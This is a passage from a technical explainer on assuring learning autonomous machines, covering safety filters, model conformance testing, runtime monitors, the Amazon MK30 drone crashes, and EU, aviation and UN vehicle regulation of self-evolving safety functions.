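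The filter uses barrier functions to keep the bank and pitch angles below 30 degrees and to limit how fast the aircraft rotates. It has to allow for forces that the model leaves out. Planning for the largest possible disturbance at all times would make it very cautious, so Raguse and colleagues add a disturbance observer, which estimates the current disturbance from the difference between predicted and measured motion. If the disturbance changes at a rate of at most $\dot{\Delta}_{\max}$ and the observer corrects its estimate at a rate $\lambda$, the error eventually shrinks to at most

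$$\frac{\dot{\Delta}_{\max}}{\lambda}.$$

A disturbance might reach 50°/s² but change by no more than 20°/s² each second. With $\lambda = 10$ per second, the filter eventually has to allow for an error of only 2°/s² instead of 50°/s². The error can be larger at the start, so the filter includes an extra margin that engineers have to choose.

Learning and filtering can interfere with each other. When the filter prevents a steep bank, the aircraft no longer follows the requested path. The policy may treat this as another error in the aircraft model and push harder against the filter. To prevent this, Raguse and colleagues include the filter's correction in the motion that the policy expects. Let $e$ be the tracking error, $K$ the conventional controller's gain, $\nu$ the learned correction, $\Delta$ the disturbance and $v_h$ the filter's correction. The actual and expected errors follow

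$$\dot{e} = -Ke + \nu + \Delta - v_h, \qquad \dot{x}_m = -Kx_m - v_h.$$

Subtracting them gives, for $e_m = e - x_m$,

$$\dot{e}_m = -Ke_m + \nu + \Delta.$$

The filter's correction cancels out. The policy can now reduce $e_m$ only by compensating for the disturbance, not by working against the filter.

In a simulated flight with changes of course, altitude and speed, the conventional controller alone exceeded the bank limit and followed pitch commands poorly. The full system followed its commands accurately except when the filter intervened because they would have broken a limit. Without the change to the expected motion, the policy's estimates grew until they reached their bounds, which could make the aircraft unstable.

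All this evidence comes from a computer model of the aircraft, and the paper presents only one flight scenario. The filter's guarantee holds only if the disturbance stays within the assumed bounds and the control surfaces are strong enough to satisfy all the limits at once. A real aircraft may respond differently from the model, as the F-16 did.

Some filters can also change. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes filters that become less restrictive as the agent learns about its surroundings. Engineers prove the filter safe for all values of certain parameters, and the machine estimates the actual values during operation. In the earlier following-distance example, a car that learns it can brake at 8 m/s² instead of 6 could reduce its gap from 47.7 to 32.5 metres. The guarantee becomes probabilistic because the car's measurements might lead to a wrong estimate.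 *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) covers filters whose safety requirements change while the machine is running.

### Speed, freedom and failure

| Method | What may change | Time needed after a change | If the change fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes proved in advance | Deleted or narrowed transitions, or network parameters within a proved region | No new proof | The agent must not make the change, or training moves the parameters back into the region |
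| Partial rechecking | One transition at a time, or a network whose parameters stay similar | Microseconds to 0.1 s in Gordon's tests without violations; longer for networks | The agent keeps its old plan, or engineers keep the old network |
| Comparing programs | PLC programs without timers | About 1 to 14 s | An engineer examines the differences |
| Fixed filter | Anything in the agent | None, but the filter checks every command | The filter replaces the unsafe command, and the agent stays as it is |

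Comparing programs suits planned upgrades, when a delay of a few seconds does not matter and an engineer is available. For an agent that learns continuously, a fixed filter is usually the most practical choice, subject to any legal rules on self-evolving machinery. It gives the agent the most freedom, and after a bad change the filter corrects the agent's command instead of triggering a search for a new plan.

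But a filter that only blocks dangerous movements would not intervene if the milling robot learned to wait forever with a finished part in the machine. To rule this out, engineers also have to recheck the plan. They can do this more slowly in the background, because the filter keeps the robot's movements safe in the meantime.

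## Where deployed machines depart from the verified model

Partial rechecks and fixed filters both rely on a model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently. For example, the delivery robot slipped far off its path despite its safety filter.

Conformance is the relation between a model and a real machine that lets a proof about the model apply to the machine. A conformant model need not be accurate, as long as it over-approximates the machine's behavior.

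### Five causes and their tests

| Cause | Example | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong motion model | The robot's wheels slip | Record real runs and check whether the model could have produced them |
| Sensing errors outside the assumed bounds | Satellite navigation is further off than the filter assumes, or a tracking system misplaces a worker's hand | Compare the readings with a more accurate instrument, in bad conditions as well as good ones |
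| Late or lost messages | A radio message arrives too late for trucks 5 metres apart, and nobody has verified the procedure for this | Delay and drop messages on purpose, and log the longest time from sensing to action |
| Surroundings that nobody modelled | A worker leaves a toolbox where the robot could clamp a hand against it | List the assumptions about the surroundings, and check them during operation as far as sensors allow |
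| Code that differs from the model | A secret library function does something that its substitute in the proof does not | Give both the same inputs and compare the outputs, again after every update |

Delayed data can look like a sensor fault. At 25 m/s, a position reading that is 0.1 seconds old is off by 2.5 metres, and replacing the sensor would not help. Engineers need time stamps in their logs to distinguish the two causes.

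Unmodelled surroundings are the hardest to test for, because the test covers only assumptions that somebody has thought of.

### Reachset conformance

The most developed way to compare a motion model with measurements is reachset conformance. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define it through reachable sets. Let $\mathcal{Y}_k(M)$ be all the outputs that the model can produce at time step $k$, and $\mathcal{Y}_k(R)$ all those that the real machine can produce. The model is reachset-conformant if

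$$\mathcal{Y}_k(R) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k(M)$$

at every step, for every starting state and every sequence of commands. If the model's set never touches an unsafe region, the machine never enters that region either.

Suppose a car brakes from 25 m/s. The model is $v' = -6 + w$, where the disturbance $w$ can change at any moment but stays between $-0.2$ and $0.2$ m/s². An engineer measures the speed in three brake tests:

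| Time | Model, $w$ up to ±0.2 | Dry road | Hot brakes | Wet road | Model, $w$ up to ±0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 18.8–19.2 m/s | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 18.5–19.5 m/s |
| 2 s | 12.6–13.4 m/s | 13.1 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 12.0–14.0 m/s |
| 3 s | 6.4–7.6 m/s | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.5 | 5.5–8.5 m/s |

The model covers the first two tests but not the wet road. The smallest range of $w$ that covers all three is ±0.5.

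This wider range lowers the weakest braking in the model from 5.8 to 5.5 m/s², so the car needs 56.8 metres to stop instead of 53.9. In the earlier example of a car following another with a reaction time of one second, the safe gap grows from 49.8 to 53.2 metres. The car has to keep this gap on dry roads too, because one model now covers both surfaces. A separate model for dry roads would allow a shorter gap, but the car would then need a reliable way to detect wet roads.

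Reachset conformance checks each moment separately. With the wider range, the model allows 18.5 m/s after one second and 14.0 m/s after two, but no single run of the model has both speeds, since the car would have to brake at only 4.5 m/s² in between. A real car that reached both speeds would still conform, and it would still stop in time, because at every moment it is no faster than the slowest-braking car in the model. But it would break a rule that holds in the model, that the car loses at least 5.5 m/s in each full second of braking.

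Rules that connect different moments, such as the drone's return to 120 metres within five seconds, generally need trace conformance, a stronger relation that requires the model to be able to reproduce each complete run of the machine. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, fitted reachset-conformant and trace-conformant models to a simulated pendulum. The reachset-conformant models covered the outputs of 99% of new runs but could not reproduce any of these runs as a whole. The trace-conformant models reproduced 98%, and their reachable sets were hardly larger.

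### What a limited number of tests supports

Recorded runs can support a claim of conformance but never prove it, because conformance is defined over every possible run and engineers have recorded only some of them.

In the braking example, the engineer fixed the 6 m/s² beforehand and fitted one number, the range of $w$. Suppose a fourth test comes from the same mix of conditions as the first three. Each of the four is then equally likely to be the one that needs the widest range. With a probability of one in four this is the new test, so the model covers it with a probability of only 75%. For $p$ fitted numbers and $n$ tests, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that the expected coverage is at least

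$$1 - \frac{p}{n+1}.$$

The one-number model needs 99 tests to reach 99%.

This is an average, and an unlucky set of tests can give a worse model. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff therefore also calculate how many tests are needed for a given level of confidence. For their pendulum model, which has five fitted numbers, 500 tests give more than 99.9999% confidence that the model covers at least 95% of new runs. Reaching the same confidence for 98% takes about 1,160 tests.

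With 98% coverage, one run in 50 can still depart from the model. Such a run is not necessarily dangerous, but the safety proof no longer applies to it. A fitted model alone therefore cannot support a claim as strong as one failure in 100 million hours.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff also used measurements from a large KUKA industrial robot. With 200 test cases, their trace-conformant models reproduced 98% of new cases on average, above the guaranteed 97%. Each case had only five readings, taken a tenth of a second apart.

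All these percentages assume that future runs take place under the same conditions as the tests, so any guarantee for a model fitted in summer does not apply on ice, however many summer tests the model covers.

### A robot that tilted its mounting

An experiment with robot arms shows how a model can fail just outside the tested range. In *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks*, Tang and Althoff (2024) had two small arms hit a wooden board. Their model has one set of equations for free movement and another for contact, with disturbance ranges for both and for the moment of impact.

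The model was fitted to ten runs of one robot, five at 0.1 m/s and five at 0.2 m/s. Its reachable set then contained every measurement at three intermediate speeds not used in the fitting. At 0.25 m/s, however, the collision force tilted the robot's mounting, a movement the model leaves out, and the measurements fell outside the reachable set.

Adding one run at 0.25 m/s was enough to cover the other runs at that speed and those at 0.225 m/s. But it also widened the model's allowance for errors in the contact force from about ±154 to ±240 newtons. The wider allowance makes it much harder to prove that the force stays below 300 newtons, the limit Tang and Althoff use as an example.

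The two robots were built for contact speeds of up to 0.2 m/s, and faster collisions can damage them. Engineers may therefore avoid the tests that would expose the problem. Tang and Althoff suggest combining a few tests at the edge of the range with many under normal conditions.

Their method needed only one extra run to extend the model to the second robot, which behaved very differently. The new model missed a few of that robot's positions, by less than 0.2 millimetres and for about 0.05 seconds.

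### A brake after a software update

Lützow, Urbano and colleagues tested a car brake on a test bench with cold, hot, dry, wet and corroded surfaces. A single model without disturbance ranges fitted these conditions badly, with a mean squared error in brake pressure roughly 8 to 16 times that of models fitted to one test each. A reachset-conformant model fitted to six of the eight tests also covered the other two. A change in software can also make a machine behave in ways its model doesn't cover.

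The researchers then doubled one setting of the pressure controller. The pressure rose faster, and for about 0.2 seconds it was outside the range the old model allowed. One new test was enough to update the disturbance ranges to cover the new behaviour.

This matters for agents that tune their own controllers. The brake's hardware had not changed, but any proof based on the old model would no longer have applied. Until engineers have new measurements, they can only widen the ranges by judgement, which gives no statistical guarantee.

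The eight tests demonstrate the method but provide little evidence of the brake's reliability, as Lützow, Urbano and colleagues acknowledge. Their formula guarantees an expected coverage of only 14% with six fitted numbers and six tests.

Engineers can also build the model from parts. The researchers fitted one model to the hydraulic unit, which turns a command into pressure, and another to the friction between pad and disc, which turns pressure into braking torque. If the first model's set contains every real pressure, the second model receives every real pressure as an input, so its set contains every real torque. They proved that this method also works for parts that run side by side and for feedback loops with a delay of at least one time step. When a part changes, engineers have to refit only that part.

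The combined model gives looser predictions than one fitted to the whole brake. It also has 21 fitted parameters, 18 from the hydraulic model and three from the friction model, so an expected coverage of 99% would take 2,099 tests.

### A monitor derived from the proof

No number of tests rules out that the machine will leave its model one day, so it helps to detect this when it happens. ModelPlex is a method for deriving such a runtime monitor from a proof in differential dynamic logic. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, use it to produce two checks:

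- The controller monitor checks whether the model allows the agent's command.
- The plant monitor compares the latest measurements with the previous ones and checks whether the model's equations of motion could connect them. "Plant" is the engineers' word for the physical system under control.

The proof for two cars assumes that the leader never brakes harder than 8 m/s². If the leader's speed drops from 25 to 16 m/s within one second, it must have braked harder than that, and the plant monitor raises an alarm.

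A second tool, VeriPhy, translates the checks and the fallback into machine code and proves each step of the translation correct. For the monitor itself, this removes one of the five causes, a difference between code and model.

If only the controller monitor's check fails, the fallback takes over and the safety proof still applies. If the plant monitor's check fails, the car also brakes, but the proof no longer guarantees that braking is enough. Suppose the follower is at the minimum gap of 47.7 metres and accelerates for one second, as the model allows, while the leader brakes at 9 m/s². The leader then stops in 4.3 metres less than the proof assumed, and the follower hits it despite the alarm. An extra 5 metres between them would have prevented the collision. A plant monitor is therefore most useful in machines that keep more than the minimum distance.

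Bohrer and colleagues tested their monitors on a simulated car that had to follow a planned path to within 1 metre and keep to speed limits. These are the results for the controller with the fewest alarms overall:

| Course | Average speed | Commands outside the model | Motion outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8% |
| Tight turns | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4% |
| Wide, fast curves | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |

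The car never broke the safety requirement. Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantee applies most of the time. That is true of the two slower courses, but on the fast one the motion failed the check two times out of three. The safe result on that course is therefore evidence that the driving controller works, but it doesn't support the proof.

A tolerance of more than 1 metre would produce fewer alarms, but the planner would have to keep a wider strip of road clear. The proof also assumes perfect sensing. If a sensor's error grows slowly, its readings can all fit the equations of motion, and the plant monitor would raise no alarm.

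### Cameras in new surroundings

It is especially hard to bound the errors of a camera, because a neural network that locates objects well in sunshine may fail in fog. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, replace the fixed error bound with probabilities:

1. They divide the possible states into cells and record the network's estimates many times in each. From these records they calculate a range for the probability of each error.
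2. A probabilistic model checker picks the worst probabilities within these ranges and calculates the lowest possible chance that the system meets its specification.
3. In new surroundings, they record new estimates and calculate how likely it is that the new error probabilities still lie within the old ranges.

The result is a two-part statement, for example that there is 70% confidence that the system succeeds in at least 58% of runs.

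In their first experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a point whose position it could measure only roughly. The guaranteed success rate was 58%, which is a very cautious bound, since every simulated run in the original surroundings succeeded. Four new sets of data from the same surroundings gave a confidence of 65% to 78%. When the researchers added a constant error to the measurements, the true success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5% across ten cases, and the confidence dropped to zero in each.

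This is the right response, but the shifts were large. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, which would probably be the difficult cases in practice, because they were not sure whether these still fitted the model. The reported confidence is also the median over all cells, so the network could be much worse in almost half of them, perhaps including those where an error does the most harm. Using the worst cell would be safer, but cells with little data would then dominate the result.

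The second experiment used a real vision network, though only in simulation. A car in a valley had to gain enough speed to climb a hill, and the network estimated its position from noisy pictures. The guaranteed chance of success was 99.91% from two starting states. In both, the car starts close to the goal and near its top speed, so the result is weak evidence about harder starts. The model has about 23,000 transitions for a system with only two variables, and Peper and colleagues name the model's size as the method's main limitation.

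### Proofs for some conditions, tests for the rest

Sensor manufacturers often guarantee accuracy under stated conditions. *ScenicProver*, a tool by Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), uses such guarantees to reduce testing. Its main example is a simulated car that must brake automatically before it gets too close to the vehicle ahead.

The car measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with radar, a laser and a camera. The radar is guaranteed to be accurate if that vehicle is wide enough, and the laser is guaranteed to be accurate if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. The software uses the median of the three values, which always falls within the range between the radar and laser values. If those two are accurate, the median is too, however wrong the camera is.

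This argument covers 35% of the simulated scenes. The researchers proved the remaining steps for these scenes in the proof checker Lean, apart from a few assumptions about the speedometer and the brakes. They could then spend all their simulation time on the other 65%.

| System | Scenes covered by proof | Guaranteed success, tests only | Guaranteed success, proof and tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 35% | 91.55% | 94.59% |
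| Drone flying along a wall in wind | 53% | 99.61% | 99.81% |

The combined method and testing alone each had eight hours of simulation and the same statistical confidence, 99.8% for the car and 99.9% for the drone. For the car, the combined method beat the eight-hour result of testing alone in 15 minutes. People took a long time to write the proofs for the car, but an AI coding agent wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes, and Lean checked them.

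The method suits agents that change often. When engineers retrain the camera's network, the proof about the median still holds, and they only have to repeat the tests that involve the camera.

The skipped tests are the ones that would show whether the manufacturers' guarantees are true. If the radar sometimes fails behind a wide truck in clear weather, the proof rests on a false assumption and no simulation covers that case, so the sensors need separate testing. The simulations also represent each sensor reading as the true distance plus an artificial error, so they cannot reveal errors that the researchers did not put in.

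### Two delivery drones that lost power in the air

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed at the company's test range in Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that the first drone delivered a package to a dummy house, returned to its landing pad and cut the power to all six propellers at a height of 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet.

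The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gave the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Nobody was hurt.

The role of the weather is disputed. Slashdot, summarising a Bloomberg report on NTSB documents, writes that the update had made the drones' laser sensors more likely to give false readings in rain, and that the software treated these readings as a landing. But according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. In both accounts, the indicated height was wrong after the update.

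So two of the five causes came together, a sensing error far outside any reasonable bound and a change in the code. The methods described so far would have had different chances of catching the fault:

- **Checking the agent's decisions:** A proof that the drone stops its propellers only if it believes it has landed would not have helped. The drone's software probably kept this rule.
- **Model checking with arbitrary sensor values:** This would have found a counterexample at once, in which the sensors report the ground while the drone is high in the air. Engineers would then have had to justify their trust in the sensors or add an independent check.
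- **A plant monitor:** Even a falling stone needs 3.7 seconds to drop 66 metres. If the indicated height jumped to zero, the monitor would have rejected the reading, and the drone could have kept its propellers running. If the indicated height sank slowly, the monitor might have missed it.
- **A conformance test after the update:** Comparing the indicated height with an independent instrument would have revealed the fault, provided that the test included the conditions that triggered it.

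The previous model, the MK27, had an independent check. Futurism reports that it had two metal switches on its underside, which the ground pressed in on landing, and that its software confirmed a landing only if two of three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30 but told Bloomberg that it had found other ways to replicate them. A two-out-of-three vote is safe if at most one sensor is wrong, but it fails if one software fault affects two sensors in the same way.

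Engineers can also create unusual surroundings on purpose. NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a February 2025 flight to test the MK30's contingency landing. Amazon's staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30 while it hovered there. The MK30 suffered substantial damage in a collision. A designer might easily leave simultaneous obstacles above and below the drone out of a model, since the drone can avoid either one alone by moving the other way.

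FLYING also reports a later accident in which two drones hit the same obstacle minutes apart. Such crashes matter for statistics as well as design, because the calculation that turned failure-free hours into a bound on the failure rate assumed that failures are independent. Drones with the same software in the same conditions can all fail together, so a thousand of them flying for one hour in good weather provide much less evidence than a thousand hours in varied conditions.

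## What regulators require as evidence

A proof depends on its model, and tests cover only the conditions testers thought to try. Someone therefore has to judge whether the combined evidence is enough before a machine enters service. Engineers often present this evidence in a safety case, a written argument that the machine is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated surroundings.

### The safety case of a mine drone

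The University of York's *Assuring the Safety of UAVs for Mine Inspection (ASUMI)* is a project on drones that survey newly dug mine tunnels that are unsafe for people. The drones have no satellite navigation, little light and few landmarks, and they may lose contact with the pilot. If that happens, a function takes over and makes the drone retrace its path and return home. ASUMI's *Taking humans out of harm's way* describes a safety case for this function.

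Many drones can land if something goes wrong, but in a mine a damaged lithium battery could ignite methane or coal dust, so even a crash in an empty tunnel is dangerous.

According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the ASUMI team analysed the hazards, derived safety requirements from them and examined how failures could depend on one another. They tested a small drone in the laboratory and used a simulator that models the mine, the drone's controls and obstacles such as people.

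A safety case arranges such material as claims, each with its own support. A simplified one for a drone like this might contain four claims:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The drone starts its return whenever it loses contact | Model checking of its decision program |
| It keeps its distance from the walls | Simulation and laboratory flights |
| Its battery lasts until it is back | An operating rule that limits the outward flight |
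| It hits nobody on the way | An operating rule that keeps people out of the tunnel, and tests of its obstacle detection |

Suppose the battery lasts 20 minutes and the drone returns at half its outward speed. The return then takes twice as long as the outward flight, so the pilot may fly outwards for at most 6 minutes and 40 seconds, even without a reserve. If the pilot flies outwards for longer, the drone will still start its return as proved, but it will run out of power and come down in the tunnel.

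A safety case also shows which claims rely on a part that has changed. If engineers retrain the obstacle detection, they must renew the support for the fourth claim but not the first. No program can check that the list of hazards is complete, so the assessor's judgement remains part of the evidence.

### Machines that learn safety functions

The European Union's main law for production equipment will be the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027 (EU-OSHA, *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*). Aircraft and motor vehicles have their own rules.

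Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023) lists six categories that a third party must always assess. Four are mechanical products such as vehicle lifts. The fifth is safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The sixth is machines with such systems built in. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, justify including these systems by citing their opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data.

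The third party is a notified body, a testing organisation that a member state has authorised. For a machine in the sixth category, it assesses only the built-in learning system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). It may examine one specimen of a type, audit the manufacturer's quality system or examine a single machine. Examining one specimen suits ordinary products, but two robots of the same type may behave differently after six months of learning in different factories.

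The regulation does not forbid learning in service, but the manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine's behaviour is intended to evolve over its whole life. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a hazard or increases a risk, and that calls for significant new protective measures.

A robot that adjusts its grip within a range covered by the original assessment would therefore probably not need a new assessment. Methods that prove a whole region of network parameters safe are legally useful here, because the region defines how far the behaviour may evolve.

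Some German test bodies are stricter. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, has published the principle that continuously learning systems must not dangerously influence safety functions. A learned agent behind a fixed safety filter could satisfy this principle, but doing so would be difficult if the filter itself kept learning.

### Does a frozen model evolve?

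Suppose a press has a camera and a neural network that stops the press when a hand comes near. The manufacturer trained the network and froze it before delivery. Whether a notified body must assess this system depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the regulation does not define.

The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that frozen networks do count, because the risk comes from behaviour that emerged in training, whether or not training continues after delivery. Intertek sells assessments of AI systems, so it would benefit from this reading.

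Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as separate properties. On that reading, a frozen network uses machine learning but may not be self-evolving. Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machine builders' association VDMA, points out that there are many gradations between software that can learn and software that cannot.

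The recitals allow both readings. They exempt software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". The press's network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its functions in the usual sense, so it meets only half of this description. It is also as opaque and dependent on data as a network that is still learning, so the broad reading seems closer to the stated reasons. But if every trained model counted, "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning", so the narrow reading seems closer to the wording.

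Official guidance has not settled what "self-evolving" means. The notified bodies' sheets explain which part of a machine to assess but do not define the term. The European Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation, and the minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) list AI as one of its two main topics.

IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the expert group approved four chapters of the application guide, on topics such as cybersecurity and vibration. The editors had not yet agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The application guide will not be binding, even once published. With the regulation about to apply, the cautious choice for the press's manufacturer is to involve a notified body.

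### What the Digital Omnibus changed

A machine with high-risk AI was due to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication.

The AI Act's detailed requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which it adopts itself unless the Parliament or the Council objects. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. They must also cover quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

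*Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, describes the machinery change as a late and long-contested amendment. Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules* reports that the industry association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed it. The consumer organisation BEUC warned that future delegated acts under the deal could weaken existing protection. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

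Notified bodies may thus have to assess learning safety functions for about 18 months before the new AI requirements apply. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply throughout this period. A manufacturer may also follow official standards developed for the AI Act, and assessors will then presume that the system meets the AI-related requirements. One of the notified bodies' sheets still relies on an article of the AI Act that no longer applies to machinery.

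The dispute about frozen models also affects the new requirements, because they cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the product needs third-party assessment. If a frozen network does not count as self-evolving, and nothing else about the machine requires third-party assessment, neither that assessment nor the new requirements apply to the network.

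### How a proof can change the classification

An AI system can be a safety component even if nobody intended it to protect people. The draft guidelines give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Although efficiency is not a safety function, the software is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure leads to discomfort or a higher bill.

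A learned optimiser that chooses a reactor's target temperature is a safety component if a bad choice could overheat the reactor. If a verified PLC program limits the target, and a separate analysis shows that the actual temperature also stays safe, the manufacturer can argue that the optimiser is not a safety component because its failure would endanger nobody.

The proof would then count indirectly as evidence, by keeping the learned part out of the high-risk class. This argument follows from the definition, which the final Omnibus kept essentially the same, but the guidelines' examples of safety components do not cover verified filters. An assessor might reject the argument if the proof leaves out an important hazard, such as a pressure peak.

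Direct credit for a formal proof is harder to obtain. The Machinery Regulation accepts technical solutions other than official standards if the technical file shows that they meet its requirements. A manufacturer can therefore submit a formal proof, but it does not carry the presumption of conformity that comes with following an official standard.

Assessors may also doubt that such proofs are possible. An article in DGUV Forum (2025) states that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI systems are safe, partly because tiny changes in conditions can alter their behaviour. This objection is fair for testing alone but too broad for small networks such as those of ACAS Xu, where verifiers cover every input in a stated range.

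### Aviation

The evidence required for a light drone depends on the flight as well as the aircraft. Kaiser, Diefenbach and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Model-Based Development and Safety Assessment for Light UAVs*, note that developers often follow the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a simplified procedure from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). This procedure requires stronger evidence for a flight over a crowd than for one over an empty field.

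EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that are frozen when the agency approves them, so it excludes learning in service. In late 2025 the agency published for consultation a first proposal to turn this guidance into formal rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap similarly separates "learned" AI from "learning" AI and deals with the learned kind first. Later rules may go further than these documents.

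The Omnibus leaves aviation's own approval system in place. When the Commission writes new aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account.

Aviation rules give formal proofs clearer credit than machinery rules do. Since 2011, DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, has allowed developers to replace some tests and reviews with formal analysis. It was written for conventional programs, but EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace have studied how formal methods could support claims about neural networks, for example that small input changes do not alter the output.

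Another route is ASTM F3269, an industry standard published in 2017 and revised in 2021. It describes how to bound the behaviour of a complex function, such as a learned pilot, with a monitor and a backup, as in the Simplex design. Developers can then focus the strictest assurance on the monitor, the switch and the backup. In principle, this would suit an agent that keeps learning, but following the standard does not by itself give permission to learn in flight. Developers still have to show that the monitor switches early enough, which was the problem with the delivery robot that slipped off its path.

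### Cars and platoons

UN regulations set the conditions for approving vehicles in many countries, though not in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, contains a requirement that is almost a formal specification. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

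$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \cdot 6} + 0.35 \text{ seconds},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed difference in metres per second. Some further conditions concern how visible the manoeuvre is. The formula describes a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the other vehicle is 10 m/s slower, the limit is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres.

An engineer could use a model to prove that a controller meets this requirement, but approval relies on an audit of the manufacturer's safety documentation and on physical tests. The wider UN rules for automated driving systems, which regulators drafted for adoption in 2026, rely on a safety case, an audit, tests and in-service monitoring. A proof can support a claim in the safety case, but it does not replace the other evidence.

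UN Regulation 156 governs software updates. The manufacturer must check whether an update affects anything the approval covers and, if so, go back to the approval authority. This works for a fleet that receives a retrained network every few months, but not well for a car that changes its own policy on the road, because there is no identifiable version to check beforehand.

Regulation 157 has no special provision for platoons. At 60 km/h, it requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, more than five times the gap in Kamali and colleagues' platoon. Several US states exempt truck platoons from their following-distance laws. These exemptions make a short gap legal, but engineers still have to determine whether the trucks can stop within it.

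### Learning and proof in the three domains

| | May the machine learn in service? | Does a formal proof earn credit? |
|---|---|---|
| EU machinery | Yes, if the risk assessment covers the intended changes. Learning safety functions need a notified body. | It can go into the technical file, but brings no presumption of conformity |
| Aircraft | Outside EASA's 2024 guidance; the US roadmap starts with models that no longer learn | Yes for conventional software, where it can replace some tests. For networks, practice is still developing. |
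| Cars under UN rules | No procedure designed for it; updates go through the manufacturer | It can support a safety case alongside audits and tests |

The machinery rules are the most permissive about learning, perhaps because a factory can fence off a robot or stop it. Aviation regulators have the most experience with formal proofs but are the most cautious about learning. An adaptive agent with a proof therefore does not clearly fit the rules in any of the three fields. Its developer would do best to prove the limits that a fixed filter enforces and present the agent as a part whose failure the filter can contain.

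### Certifying the reasons for a decision

These rules mostly concern what a machine does. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* that certification sometimes has to consider why the machine did it. Their example is a car that breaks the speed limit. The car may have a wrong belief about the limit, which is a fault, or it may have concluded that speeding briefly is the only way to avoid an accident, which may be a good decision.

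One proposal is to divide an autonomous system into three layers and certify each with methods suited to it. The lowest layer handles reactions, such as keeping the car in its lane. The middle one follows explicit rules, such as speed limits. The highest applies general principles when the rules conflict or do not cover the situation. The rules layer suits model checking best, because a checker can test every decision against a formal version of each rule.

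For the highest layer, lawmakers must first decide whether a car may speed to avoid a crash. A model checker could show that the car speeds only when it believes a crash is otherwise unavoidable, but Fisher and colleagues note that, when they wrote, German law did not allow speeding even to save a life. They also found that most existing standards contained little or nothing about autonomy, and that no tool could automatically turn a written standard into a formal specification.

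The proposal by Fisher and colleagues to separate reactions, rules and principles has influenced research more than law. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a 2024 workshop in which Fisher took part, still describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved and lists evidence for certification among the open challenges. The EU's machinery rules classify a system by its safety function and its ability to evolve, and do not make the separation that the proposal recommends.

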